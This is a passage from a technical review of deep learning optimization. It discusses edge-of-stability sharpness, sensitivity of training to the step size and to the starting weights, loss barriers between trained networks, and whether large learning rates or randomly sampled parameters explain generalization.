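In Matveev and colleagues' results, the final sharpness can still be roughly predicted from η. Liang and Montúfar found that this trend can break down at larger step sizes. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 25 from each of two classes. They drew the starting weights once and used them for every run, so only the step size changed. Each run lasted up to 5,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent on the mean squared error, ending early if the loss fell below 10⁻⁶ or rose above 10⁴.

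At smaller step sizes, the final sharpness and the final norm both varied smoothly with η, and the sharpness stayed close to 2/η. At larger step sizes, both became erratic, changing substantially with small changes in η. The sharpness still stayed below 2/η, but it took almost every value in that range, so the threshold no longer predicted it.

They repeated the sweep with Polyak momentum, which adds a fixed fraction of the previous step to each new one. For a fraction of 0.9, the stability threshold rises from 2/η to 3.8/η. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues ran experiments in which the sharpness rose to the corresponding threshold and levelled off there. In the sweep, the final sharpness values at small step sizes clustered instead of following the 3.8/η curve. At large step sizes they scattered, as they did without momentum.

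With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the final sharpness was below 2/η even at small step sizes. This is a known effect of the loss function, whose second derivative shrinks as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. The sharpness therefore drops late in training. Here too, the results were regular at small step sizes and erratic at large ones.

The scatter resembles what the theorem predicts for random starts near the convergence boundary, where every sharpness up to 2/η is possible. But the theorem is about different starts at a fixed step size, while the sweep changes the step size and keeps the start fixed. For the two-factor model with y = 0, running gradient descent with step size η is equivalent to multiplying the start by √η and using step size 1. A ReLU network trained on real targets has no such exact equivalence, so sensitivity to η is only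 indirect evidence of sensitivity to the start.

Part of the scatter below 2/η may also have a simpler cause. If the sharpness starts above 2/η, gradient descent often makes an early jump, called a catapult, to a flatter region. Progressive sharpening can bring the sharpness back up to 2/η only if enough training remains. A network that fits 50 images quickly may finish training well before then, at a sharpness that depends on how far the catapult lowered it. This would explain why the values lie below the curve, but it would explain their erratic dependence on η only if the jumps were sensitive to small changes in η.

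The sweep also cannot show the distribution of endpoints examined in the factorization sections, because its runs all began from the same starting point and used different step sizes, which have different thresholds.

Lee and Lee (2026) found no comparable breakdown in a larger sweep, reported in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*. They trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 4,096 images, using plain SGD and various forms of momentum, for a total of ten optimizers. They tried six step sizes per factor of ten for each optimizer, from 10⁻⁷ upwards, and every run had the same starting point and lasted 200,000 steps. They rescaled the step sizes to account for momentum, since a momentum of 0.9 makes the effective step ten times larger in the usual formulation. After rescaling, the results of all ten optimizers nearly coincided at small and medium step sizes. At the largest step sizes where training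 did not diverge, sharpness was inversely proportional to the effective step size, with a constant that depended on the optimizer.

The two sweeps differ in many ways that could account for the contrast. Lee and Lee used a much harder task, tanh units in their main network, and forty times as many steps, which left more time for progressive sharpening. They also took the median sharpness over 51 measurements, which smooths out short-term fluctuations but would not hide large differences between the solutions of different runs. Their result shows that a scattered regime does not have to appear before training diverges, at least in a sweep with six step sizes per factor of ten.

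### Small batches, adaptive optimizers and shrinking steps

Practical training rarely uses the full batch, a fixed step size and plain gradient descent together. Sampling noise already lowers the sharpness at which training settles. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by adding noise to the equations for x and y. For the sharpness to remain steady, the average of x² must still equal 2α/β. If noise adds η²σᵤ² to x² at every step, where σᵤ² is now the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction, the multiplier 1 + ηy must shrink x² by the same amount. So y must be negative, and to first order the sharpness settles below 2/η by

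ηβσᵤ²/(4α).

This difference is called the stochastic sharpness gap. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so smaller batches should lead to flatter solutions. With η = 0.01 and a threshold of 200, the sharpness of a two-hidden-layer tanh network settled at 207.8 with the full batch of 5,000 images, 207.4 with batches of 1,000, and 190.8 with batches of 50. The gap was much larger for a convolutional network, whose sharpness was 202 with the full batch and 131 with batches of 50. As the batch size grew, the gap shrank slightly faster than the formula predicts.

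The final sharpness under SGD therefore depends on the step size, the batch size and the network, so 2/η alone can be a poor estimate. The formula also assumes that the noise is small enough for training to stay near the constrained path, which excludes the chaotic regime.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each parameter. The threshold then applies to the Hessian after the same rescaling, so η does not fix the ordinary sharpness. In the full-batch experiments of *The Road Taken*, the median rescaled sharpness was 0.96 times the threshold for Adam and 0.97 times for its variant AdamW. For AdaGrad, which keeps reducing its steps as gradients accumulate, it ranged from 1.4 to 21 times the threshold. RMSProp is Adam without momentum, and its central flow implies that it adjusts its steps to the local curvature and also moves towards regions where it can take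 larger steps.

Decaying the step size raises the threshold. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new threshold of 300. Much of the flatness that large steps produce can therefore disappear if training continues long enough with small ones, though a late cut leaves less time for this.

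The evidence for a scattered regime covers only a few of these settings:

| Setting | Final or settled sharpness at moderate steps | Evidence on scatter at larger steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch, squared error | Near 2/η | Scatter in the sweep by Liang and Montúfar |
| Full batch, cross-entropy | Often below 2/η | Scatter in the same study |
| Full batch, momentum 0.9 | Clustered in the sweep, near 3.8/η in earlier work | Scatter in the same study |
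| Batches of 4,096, with and without momentum | Inversely proportional to the effective step size | No separate scattered regime in the sweep by Lee and Lee |
| Small batches | Below 2/η by a gap that depends on the batch | Not tested in these experiments |
| Adaptive optimizers | Depends on the rescaled Hessian | Not tested in these experiments |
| Decaying step size | Rises after each cut | Not tested in these experiments |

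A suitable test for decaying schedules would start several runs in the scattered regime and then reduce the step size identically in each. Progressive sharpening could bring their sharpness back to a common value even if the runs ended at different parameters and computed different functions, so the test would need to measure more than final sharpness.

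## Repeated training from slightly perturbed starts

The most direct way researchers test sensitivity to initialization is to copy a network's starting weights, add a tiny perturbation to one copy, train both in the same way with the same step size, and compare the results. The step-size sweeps in the previous section instead varied η from a single start.

The easiest way to compare the trained copies is to measure the distance between their parameters, but this reveals little about what they have learned, since an overparametrized model can compute the same function with very different parameters. Comparing their predictions on the same inputs tests more directly whether they have learned the same function. Researchers also compute the loss along the straight line between the two sets of parameters to check whether both lie in the same low-loss region.

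### Measuring the rate of separation

The Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which nearby runs separate exponentially. If the distance between two runs is d(t) after t steps, the exponent measured over the first τ steps is

Λ = (1/τ) log(d(τ)/d(0)).

Each step of gradient descent multiplies a very small error by I − ηH, so the exponent depends on the step size and the curvature along the whole run. On the convergence boundary of the factorization problem, where each step triples the error in the angle, a typical run has an exponent of log 3, or about 1.10. The two nearby starts compared step by step earlier began 0.016 apart and ended 0.44 apart, a 27-fold increase in five steps, which gives an average exponent of 0.66.

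The textbook definition of the Lyapunov exponent takes the limit of infinitely many steps. For a run that converges to a stable minimizer, this limit cannot be positive, because small errors eventually stop growing. Experiments on networks therefore measure the exponent over an initial window, before the distance between runs levels off. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* adds that a positive exponent is necessary for chaos but not sufficient. Under the map x → 2x, for example, two runs separate exponentially while both go to infinity.

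Copies can also drift apart without exponential growth. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, trained an 83-parameter network with full-batch gradient descent to classify three species of iris. At η = 0.01 the loss fell steadily, yet perturbed copies kept moving slowly away from the original, whether the perturbation was 10⁻¹⁴ or 10⁻². They think the most likely cause is the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the outputs grow, even after the network has classified the examples correctly, so every run continues to move outwards. At η = 1 the separation was exponential. Among starts with a clear exponential phase, the average exponent was 0.33, so the distance grew by 39 percent per step.

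### A digit classifier at large step sizes

In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025) repeated the experiment on a larger network. It has 784 inputs, 64 hidden tanh units, 10 outputs and 50,890 parameters, and they trained it on 60,000 MNIST digits with full-batch gradient descent. For each of 50 random starts, they made five copies and added a random number between −10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸ to every parameter of each copy.

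At η = 10, the distance between copies grew exponentially for about 30 steps, with an average exponent of 0.68. At that rate the distance almost doubles each step, and 30 steps multiply it by about 700 million, enough to turn a difference of 10⁻⁸ into one of order one. At small step sizes, no start showed exponential growth. The share of starts with exponential growth rose mainly between η = 1 and η = 10 and reached nearly 100 percent at about η = 7.5.

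Training also reached 90 percent test accuracy in the fewest steps near η = 7.5. Jiménez-González and colleagues found the same pattern on the iris data and CIFAR-10, and when they used other activation functions, an extra hidden layer, a penalty on large weights or a convolutional network. They suggest that a short chaotic phase helps gradient descent search the parameter space. But we would expect training to be fastest near the onset of instability even if chaos contributed nothing, because larger steps speed up training until instability begins to slow it down. Experiments that vary only η cannot distinguish between these explanations.

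The value 7.5 is no guide to other networks, because the starting weights were unusually large. Their standard deviation was 1, compared with about 0.05 in the first layer under a common scheme that sets the variance to 2/n for n inputs. Large weights push tanh units towards their flat ends, where gradients are small, which may be why such large steps still worked.

In their runs at η = 7.5 and η = 10, the sharpness settled close to 2/η, so sharpness can be predictable even when the parameters separate exponentially. In the erratic regime of Liang and Montúfar's step-size sweep, by contrast, the final sharpness was unpredictable too.

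### How the endpoints are spread

In a second paper, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) looked at where the copies end. They reduced each state of the network to a single number by computing the distances between the states it passes through during training, then placing those states on a line so that the distances change as little as possible. They took the average position over the last 50 steps as the endpoint. At each step size they compared one run with 25 perturbed copies. The 26 endpoints stayed within a narrow interval at step sizes below about 7.5 and spread out widely at larger ones.

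Jiménez-González and colleagues fixed η = 10 and made 250 perturbed copies of each of 10 starts to study the distribution within that spread. They sorted the endpoints from each start, measured the gaps between neighbours and divided them by the average gap. After this rescaling, the 10 sets of gaps were statistically indistinguishable (p ≈ 0.93). On a logarithmic scale, all 2,500 gaps fit a single skewed bell curve with a longer tail towards small gaps. The researchers interpret this common shape as a reflection of how minima are arranged in the loss landscape.

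Independent random points produce a similar curve even with no loss landscape involved. If many points fall independently and uniformly on an interval, the gaps between neighbouring points, divided by their average, follow an exponential distribution. The logarithms of these gaps are also skewed towards small values. The following comparison is not in the paper. Its middle row uses the parameters of the published fit, and its last row assumes 251 independent endpoints from a normal distribution.

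| Source of the gaps | Mean of log₁₀(gap / average gap) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform endpoints | −0.25 | 0.56 |
| Published fit | −0.32 | 0.60 |
| Independent normal endpoints | −0.39 | 0.62 |

The fit lies about halfway between a flat distribution and a bell-shaped one, and all three rows are close together. Gap sizes don't distinguish such distributions well because they depend mostly on the randomness of independent draws, whatever smooth curve the draws come from. This also makes the agreement between the 10 starts less surprising, since dividing by the average gap removes differences in scale. A few tight clusters of endpoints would have produced a much wider range of gaps, so the test is evidence against such clusters.

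With 2,500 gaps, the difference between −0.25 and −0.32 is too large to be chance, so the positions on the line are probably not exactly uniform. The endpoints could still be evenly spread in parameter space, because projecting onto a line changes the shape of a distribution. For instance, points spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions form a bell curve when projected onto a line. The spacing test is therefore weak evidence either way on whether the endpoints are uniform.

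Jiménez-González and colleagues treat the endpoints as local minima, but a stable average over 50 steps does not establish this. The average is also stable when a run oscillates around a fixed position or moves in a direction that barely changes the projection. Confirming a minimum would require checking that the gradient vanishes and that the loss does not curve downwards in any direction.

### A grid of starts for a small ReLU network

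Liang and Montúfar mapped a larger region of starts for a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 25 units, trained on 50 CIFAR-10 images with squared error and η = 0.05. They placed a grid of 300 × 300 starts on a random plane through the parameter space, ran up to 3,000 steps of gradient descent from each, and coloured each start by the final loss and sharpness of its run.

With a weight decay of 0.001, some starts fit the data, some ended at worse solutions and some diverged, and these three groups formed a pattern that looked fractal. The final sharpness also changed erratically from one start to the next and took a wide range of values below 2/η, which is 40 here. Every run had the same threshold, so differences in the threshold cannot explain this spread, whereas they might in a sweep over step sizes.

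The patterns looked much the same without weight decay. In this respect, the ReLU network is more like the factorization problems with general matrices or three factors than like scalar factorization.

The starting weights were at a distance of 36 to 48 from the origin, whereas random weights with variance 2/n would put this network at a distance of about 10. Neighbouring grid points differ by roughly 0.1 percent of the size of the weights, far more than the 10⁻⁸ change in the MNIST experiments. The maps therefore show strong sensitivity at one scale of perturbation, for unusually large weights near the edge of convergence. A histogram of the 90,000 final sharpness values would show which values are common, as the histograms for scalar factorization did, but the published figures include only the maps.

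### Loss barriers

For two trained networks with about the same loss, *BUMP* (2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss on the straight line between them minus their average loss. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

The height of the loss barrier between two minima is not a reliable measure of how much they differ in sharpness. For the loss ½(uv − 1)², the minimizers (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have sharpness 2 and 4.25, but the barrier between them is only about 0.008, because uv is 1.125 at the midpoint. The minimizers (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same sharpness and compute the same function, but the line between them passes through the origin, where the loss is 0.5.

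In larger networks, such equivalent pairs usually arise from permutation symmetry. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 25 units has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orderings. Researchers therefore often reorder one network's units to match the other's before measuring the barrier. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), networks are usually linearly connected only if they shared the early part of training or were aligned in this way.

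Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced barriers as a test of stability in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They copied a network partway through training, trained the two copies with different batch orders and data augmentation, and measured the barrier between them at the end of training. If the network had trained long enough before the split, the copies ended up linearly connected. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the experiment and also measured curvature. For late splits, the loss hardly changed along the line between the copies, but the curvature still varied.

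### One changed weight

Different batch orders keep pushing the two copies apart throughout training, so the design by Frankle and colleagues cannot show how a single disturbance grows. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise in *The Butterfly Effect*. Both copies receive the same batches in the same order with the same augmentation, and the hardware performs the same arithmetic each time. Without a perturbation, the two copies were identical.

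Their main experiment trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with SGD. The step size rose to 0.1 over the first 2 percent of training and then fell linearly. At a chosen time, they perturbed one copy of the network along either a random batch's gradient or a random Gaussian direction. They measured the perturbation's size relative to the network's initial weights.

At the start of training, a perturbation of 0.01 percent led to a large barrier between the trained networks. Changing one weight was enough, even though this disturbance was well below the noise from non-deterministic hardware. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) had already reported that changing the last binary digit of one weight made trained models vary about as much as other sources of randomness did.

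The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them just 0.5 percent of the way through training. The step size was still rising then, so these copies also trained at its peak of 0.1. Their greater stability must therefore come from how the network had changed during that first 0.5 percent of training. When applied halfway through training, only perturbations of 10 percent left any barrier. Those copies had less training left and took smaller steps, which probably also helped.

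The distance between the parameters did not grow exponentially in these experiments, unlike in the MNIST network at η = 10. Its growth was nearly the same for all perturbation sizes. A brief period of exponential growth at the very beginning could erase the effect of the initial size, but Kwok and colleagues do not establish the mechanism.

### Different functions or only different parameters?

If the perturbation had only reordered the hidden units, aligning the two copies should have lowered the barrier. Kwok and colleagues tried this with a standard matching algorithm, and the barriers did not shrink. The algorithm doesn't always find the best ordering, but the same kind of matching does reduce barriers between networks that started from unrelated weights, so reordering is an unlikely explanation.

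They also compared the outputs of the last block of layers on 1,000 images, using a similarity measure that ignores reordering. Earlier and larger perturbations led to less similar outputs, and pairs with higher barriers tended to be less similar. For ResNet-20, averaging the outputs of the two copies improved test accuracy more when the copies were less similar. Averaging could not improve accuracy if the copies made identical predictions.

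Separate runs can disagree on individual images while reaching almost the same accuracy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) connects this disagreement to calibration. Among images that 70 percent of runs label "cat", about 70 percent are cats. Jordan proves that when runs are calibrated in this way, their accuracy on a finite test set must vary.

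In other cases the parameters separate and little else changes. Kwok and colleagues took a larger network, ResNet-50, that had already trained on CIFAR-100 and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Starting from the latest checkpoint, they perturbed copies near the beginning of this second stage:

| Size of perturbation | Final distance between parameters | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 39.4 | 0.00 |
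| 0.1% | 39.5 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 40.4 | 0.00 |

Making the perturbation a thousand times smaller barely changed the final distance, so the parameters were very sensitive to the start. Yet every pair stayed in one linearly connected region. The spread of endpoints in the MNIST experiments could be harmless in the same way, because it reflects only differences in parameters. Jiménez-González and colleagues show details for only one pair of runs, whose test accuracies stopped moving together after about 20 steps. The copies therefore made different predictions during training, but this does not show how much their final predictions differed.

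Pre-training does not always have this stabilizing effect. For the language model BERT, the checkpoint with the most pre-training produced the largest barriers on two of the five tasks that Kwok and colleagues tested.

### Varying the step size alone

The MNIST experiments come closest to isolating the effect of the step size, because full-batch training has no batch order to control and the network, data and perturbation size stay the same as η changes. The reported comparisons across step sizes cover the rate of separation, training speed and the spread of endpoints, but not barriers or differences in the final predictions.

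Kwok and colleagues measure barriers while controlling batch order and hardware noise, but they change the step-size schedule instead of comparing constant step sizes. Extending the warm-up from 2 to 20 percent of training, with the same peak of 0.1, made ResNet-20 more stable. Combining the longer warm-up with a wider, shallower network helped further, though perturbations at the start still produced barriers. The warm-up result agrees with the idea that large early steps amplify small differences. Their results on batch size and weight decay are harder to use because the main text and the appendix draw opposite conclusions about both.

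*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) notes that small step sizes and large batches counteract the effects of SGD noise. But when the two copies train on different batches, a smaller step size also shrinks the disturbance that each batch causes. A lower barrier could therefore mean either that training amplifies differences less or that there were smaller differences to amplify.

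The existing MNIST design could settle part of this. At each step size, one could align the hidden units of the 26 endpoints and then measure the loss barriers between them. This would show whether the copies that suddenly spread apart near η = 7.5 end up in different low-loss regions or stay within the same one.

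## Learning-rate comparisons and random sampling: does the choice of minimum affect generalization?

Two copies of a network can end training with parameters that are far apart and still make the same predictions, so reaching a different minimum need not change how well a network performs on new data. Researchers have used two methods to test whether it does. Some train the same network with several step sizes and compare the test error or the learned features. Others draw random parameters, keep the draws that fit the training data, and compare these networks with ones trained by gradient descent.

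Larger step sizes often give better test results. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) describe a sharp transition between small and large step sizes. They report that step sizes above the transition lead to flatter minima and often to the best performance. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and saw test errors from 12 to 35 percent, depending on the step size and its schedule.

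### What else changes with the step size

After the same number of updates, a run with smaller steps has usually moved a shorter distance and may fit the training data less closely. Many experiments start with large steps and shrink them later, so the schedule differs as well. With SGD, each update also includes a random gradient error multiplied by the step size, so larger steps add more noise. In the model that Andriushchenko and colleagues analyse, the relevant quantity is the step size divided by the batch size, so a tenfold larger step acts like a tenfold smaller batch.

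One of their small experiments rules out two of these explanations, the number of updates and the final training loss. They used a random ReLU network with two units in each hidden layer to label 50 examples, then trained a network with ten units per layer on those examples. After 10,000 iterations, every run had the same training loss of about 0.001, but the test loss was lower in the runs that used large steps for longer. The schedule and the noise could still explain this difference.

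The effect was also large in a deeper network, DenseNet-100. It was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with batches of 256 images and no weight decay, momentum or data augmentation. The test error was about 60 percent with small steps and 35 percent with large initial steps.

### Step size or noise?

Mohtashami, Jaggi and Stich (2023), in *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, tried to change the step size while keeping the noise the same. They trained ResNet-18 without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, using momentum and weight decay. One run used η = 0.01 for 200 passes through the data. A second used η = 0.001 for 2,000 passes, to keep η times the number of steps the same. A third also used η = 0.001, but took ten steps on each batch before drawing the next.

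Repeating the batch restores the noise because the errors no longer cancel. If one small step adds an error with variance 1, ten steps on different batches give a total variance of about 10. When all ten steps use the same batch, their errors point in nearly the same direction, so the total variance is about 100, the same as for one step ten times as large.

Averaged over three runs, the large step size gave much better test accuracy than the small one. Repeating batches narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the results on CIFAR-100 were similar. Repeating batches did not help in runs without momentum and weight decay, at step sizes of 0.05 and 0.005. Mohtashami and colleagues conclude that large steps have an effect that extra noise cannot replace.

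But the match between the two kinds of noise is only approximate. Suppose the loss on one batch is quadratic, with curvature c in some direction. If ηc = 2 for the large step, ten steps of a tenth the size move the parameters less than half as far in that direction, because the gradient shrinks with each small step. If ηc = 0.2, they move the parameters 91 percent as far. Repeating batches therefore reproduces the noise well in flat directions and badly in steep ones, where large steps differ most from small ones. Some of the remaining gap could come from this weaker noise.

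Mohtashami and colleagues also ran full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. They trained with small steps for 20 passes, then compared η = 0.001 and η = 0.01 from the same point. With the larger step size, the loss spiked and the parameters took a different path, which they continued to follow even after η was reduced to 0.001. The researchers interpret this as an escape from a sharp region. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from the start to later points on the new path, so no barrier separated them. The experiment shows that the step size alone can change the path, but the researchers did not use it to compare generalization.

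### Fewer and more specialised features

Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that large steps improve generalization by making networks use fewer features. They measured the average share of units in a layer that are active on an input, counting units with nearly identical activations as one. In the last block of DenseNet-100, this share was typically 50 to 60 percent with small steps and 10 to 20 percent with large ones.

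Their explanation combines step size and noise. Running SGD on a squared-error loss is equivalent to running full-batch gradient descent with random errors added to the labels, and the size of these errors depends on the current training loss. Normally, the noise fades as the network fits the data. When the steps are so large that the iterates bounce between the walls of a valley, the loss levels off and the noise persists. They argue that this noise shrinks features the network does not need, and that the network fits the data closely only once the steps get smaller.

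This account fits the contrast between SGD and full-batch gradient descent in diagonal linear networks, which Andriushchenko and colleagues also show in their experiments. For deep networks it remains a conjecture. Sparsity and test accuracy improved together, but they leave open whether one causes the other. Larger steps did not always help. In a regression problem with 12 examples, very large steps simplified the network so much that it could no longer fit all 12.

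### Which initial step sizes work best

In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) look for the range in which large steps help. Normalization layers complicate this because they make a network's output independent of the overall size of many weights. The effect of a given step then depends on how large those weights have become, so the researchers keep the norm of the weights fixed in their main experiments.

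In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at one constant step size, then for another 200 at a smaller one. The outcome depended on how the first step size compared with the convergence threshold, the step size above which SGD no longer fits the training data in the time allowed.

| First step size | Result after training with smaller steps |
|---|---|
| Below the threshold | Little or no improvement over the first stage |
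| Slightly above it | Best test accuracy, whichever smaller step size followed |
| Far above it | Lower accuracy, which depended on the smaller step size |

When the first step size was slightly above the threshold, the solutions reached with different smaller step sizes were close together and linearly connected. When the first step size was far above the threshold, the solutions were farther apart and often separated by barriers in training error. The pattern also appeared in ordinary training with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, where the best runs reached about 95 percent test accuracy.

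The convergence threshold is lower than the step size at which training breaks down completely. These results therefore do not test whether generalization worsens near the largest convergent step size of full-batch gradient descent, where Liang and Montúfar found erratic endpoints.

Training time explains part of the advantage. Near the threshold, Sadrtdinov and colleagues continued training at a constant step size until the loss reached 0.001, allowing up to 20,000 passes. Test accuracy was then about the same as with a switch to smaller steps, but training took far longer, so the schedule's main benefit in this range was speed. They expect that a constant step size would not reach the very best accuracy in any realistic time, but they are extrapolating from how steeply the training time rose.

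The step-size schedule also affects accuracy. A run that began with steps far above the threshold recovered nearly the best accuracy if it spent 200 passes slightly above the threshold before moving to small steps. This run trained 200 passes longer than the runs that skipped the middle stage, so the extra training may have contributed.

To study what the networks learned, Sadrtdinov and colleagues built data with 16 features, each sufficient to classify every example. With small steps, networks relied on all the features about equally and learned none reliably. With steps slightly above the threshold, they specialized in a few features and generalized best. Still larger steps made it harder for them to learn any feature. On CIFAR-10, the best step sizes made the network rely most on patterns of medium spatial frequency, which are finer than broad patches of color and coarser than pixel-level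 detail.

Sparsity therefore peaked at an intermediate step size in these experiments. These experiments measured sparsity in the input features, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues counted active units, so the two measures need not change together.

### Different examples benefit

Test error is an average over examples, so it can hide a trade-off between them. Kwag and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks until its sharpness first reached 2/η, then split the run in two. One copy kept η = 0.01 and stayed at the edge of stability, while the other switched to η = 0.005. Both copies started from the same weights and used the full batch, so neither initialization nor sampling noise could explain a difference. The researchers compared the copies at equal values of η times the number of steps, because at equal step counts the copy with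 smaller steps would have moved only half as far.

They tracked four groups of 50 images. Keeping the larger step size sped up learning on mislabelled images and on images they had artificially moved far from the rest of their class. Halving it sped up learning on typical images and on ambiguous ones near the boundary between classes. When they halved the step size long after the sharpness had levelled off, the two copies ended with similar results.

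Learning wrong labels faster is hardly an advantage in itself. Which images benefited from larger steps also depended on the loss function and the number of classes. With cross-entropy, only the mislabelled images benefited. On small ImageNet images with five or ten classes, halving the step size helped every group.

Kwag and colleagues tested whether these differences affect performance after training by slightly altering 50 ambiguous test images to provoke mistakes. Larger steps made the network more robust when ambiguous training images had the most influence on the steepest direction of the loss. The result reversed when the artificially displaced images had the most influence. Each comparison used a single random seed, so the results only suggest that the benefit of large steps depends on the data.

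### Does flatness explain the benefit?

A common explanation for the advantage of large steps is that they lead to flatter minima. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) describes the older argument behind it, that solutions in flat valleys generalize well and those in sharp ravines do not.

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness can change without the function changing. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, so its test error stays the same, but its sharpness generally changes. Similarly, the minimizers (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) of the two-factor model give the same function but have different sharpness. Sharpness at one parameter setting therefore cannot determine generalization.

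The example shows that a function that generalizes well can be represented by sharp parameter settings, but flatness could still help if functions that generalize poorly had no flat ones. The lowest sharpness at which a given network can represent a function depends only on the function, so rescaling the parameters cannot change it. The generalization theorems for stable minima rely on this, which is why they are most useful for low-dimensional inputs.

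Rescaling also matters less when we compare networks that come from the same training procedure. Gradient descent starting from ordinary random weights does not visit every rescaled version of a function, so flatness and test accuracy can be correlated among the networks it reaches. Sadrtdinov and colleagues removed some of the ambiguity by fixing the norm of the weights, though they acknowledge that this does not account for the rescaling of individual ReLU units.

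The measured relationship between sharpness and generalization varies even without artificial rescaling. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite work by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) in which full-batch gradient descent with large steps reached flat solutions that generalized poorly. According to Sadrtdinov and colleagues, larger constant steps below the convergence threshold are associated with lower sharpness and better generalization, but the relationship is more complicated for runs that start above the threshold. Kwag and colleagues suggest that results differ across studies partly because different groups of examples control the steepest direction in different datasets.

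Flatness can still be a useful indicator of generalization within one training setup. But none of the comparisons above shows that flatness causes better generalization, because none changes the flatness of the learned function without also changing the noise, the features or the training time.

### Fitting the data by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, went further than comparing learning rates and trained networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess-and-check, removes the optimizer's bias by drawing parameter vectors uniformly at random until one classifies every training example correctly. They conclude that the tendency to generalize does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

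Guessing is practical only for small training sets. If each guess had an independent 50 percent chance of getting each label right, about one guess in a million would fit 20 labels, and about one in a trillion would fit 40. Real networks favour some labellings over others, so the odds can be much better, but success still becomes rarer as the training set grows. Agreement on small datasets is therefore weak evidence about the large datasets where step size makes a big difference.

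For larger problems, Mingard and colleagues' work on SGD as a Bayesian sampler used Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide random networks, instead of direct guessing. They estimated how often random parameters that fit the training data would produce each set of test predictions. These probabilities correlated strongly with how often SGD produced the same predictions. This comparison is more informative than average test error because it distinguishes between networks that make equally many mistakes on different images. They also found smaller differences that depended on training settings, so the step size may also have an effect.

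### Why random networks can generalize

Theory suggests a reason guessing can work. Suppose a narrow network of width w computes the correct function. We can copy it into a network of width W and depth D by using w units in each layer and switching off the rest with negative biases. The weights out of the switched-off units have no effect, so they can take any value. Only about wW of the roughly W² weights between two layers need particular values.

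If each of the wWD constrained weights reduces the available volume by a factor of q, at least about q^(−wWD) of all parameter settings compute the correct function. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of new inputs fits n random examples with probability at most e^(−tn). So when tn is clearly larger than wWD log q, networks with error above t make up only a small share of those that fit the data. For W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, wWD is 100,000, while the network has about nine million weights between its hidden layers.

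Buzaglo and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2024 for weights that take a limited set of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend it to continuous weights drawn uniformly between −M and M. A continuous weight has probability zero of taking an exact value, so they let each constrained weight vary within a small interval and show that the output barely changes. If the narrow network has depth d, their bound on the error is proportional to

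wdWD/n,

apart from logarithmic factors. The factor d appears because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, and for particularly stable networks it can be much smaller.

The theorem also allows some wrong labels, which the sampled network must fit. If a constant fraction ε of labels is wrong, the guaranteed error is roughly proportional to Wε, again with other factors. For a width W of 1,000, this is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong, so the theorem does not explain how wide networks cope with ordinary levels of label noise. In matrix factorization, guess-and-check improves with depth but gets worse with width, and it is provably worse than gradient descent in wide models.

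### A reference measure that depends on the prior

Random sampling supplies the reference measure that experiments on deep networks otherwise lack. We choose a prior, meaning a distribution from which to draw the parameters, and keep the draws that fit the data. Their distribution can then serve as the baseline for the endpoints of gradient descent. "Uniform" still depends on the choice of prior. For the curve uv = 1, a short calculation gives the share of nearly exact fits that lie near minimizers with sharpness below 6:

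| Prior for u and v | Share with sharpness below 6 |
|---|---|
| Uniform between −3 and 3 | 80% |
| Uniform between −10 and 10 | 38% |
| Uniform between −100 and 100 | 19% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 97% |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 64% |

If 71 percent of the endpoints of gradient descent had sharpness below 6, as in the earlier sample of 21, they would be flatter than typical draws from three of these priors and sharper than typical draws from the other two. A comparison in a deep network also depends on the choice of prior. In Madhow and Wang's theorem, the error bound depends on the weight limit M only logarithmically, so the guarantee changes little with M even though the distribution of sharpness can change a lot.

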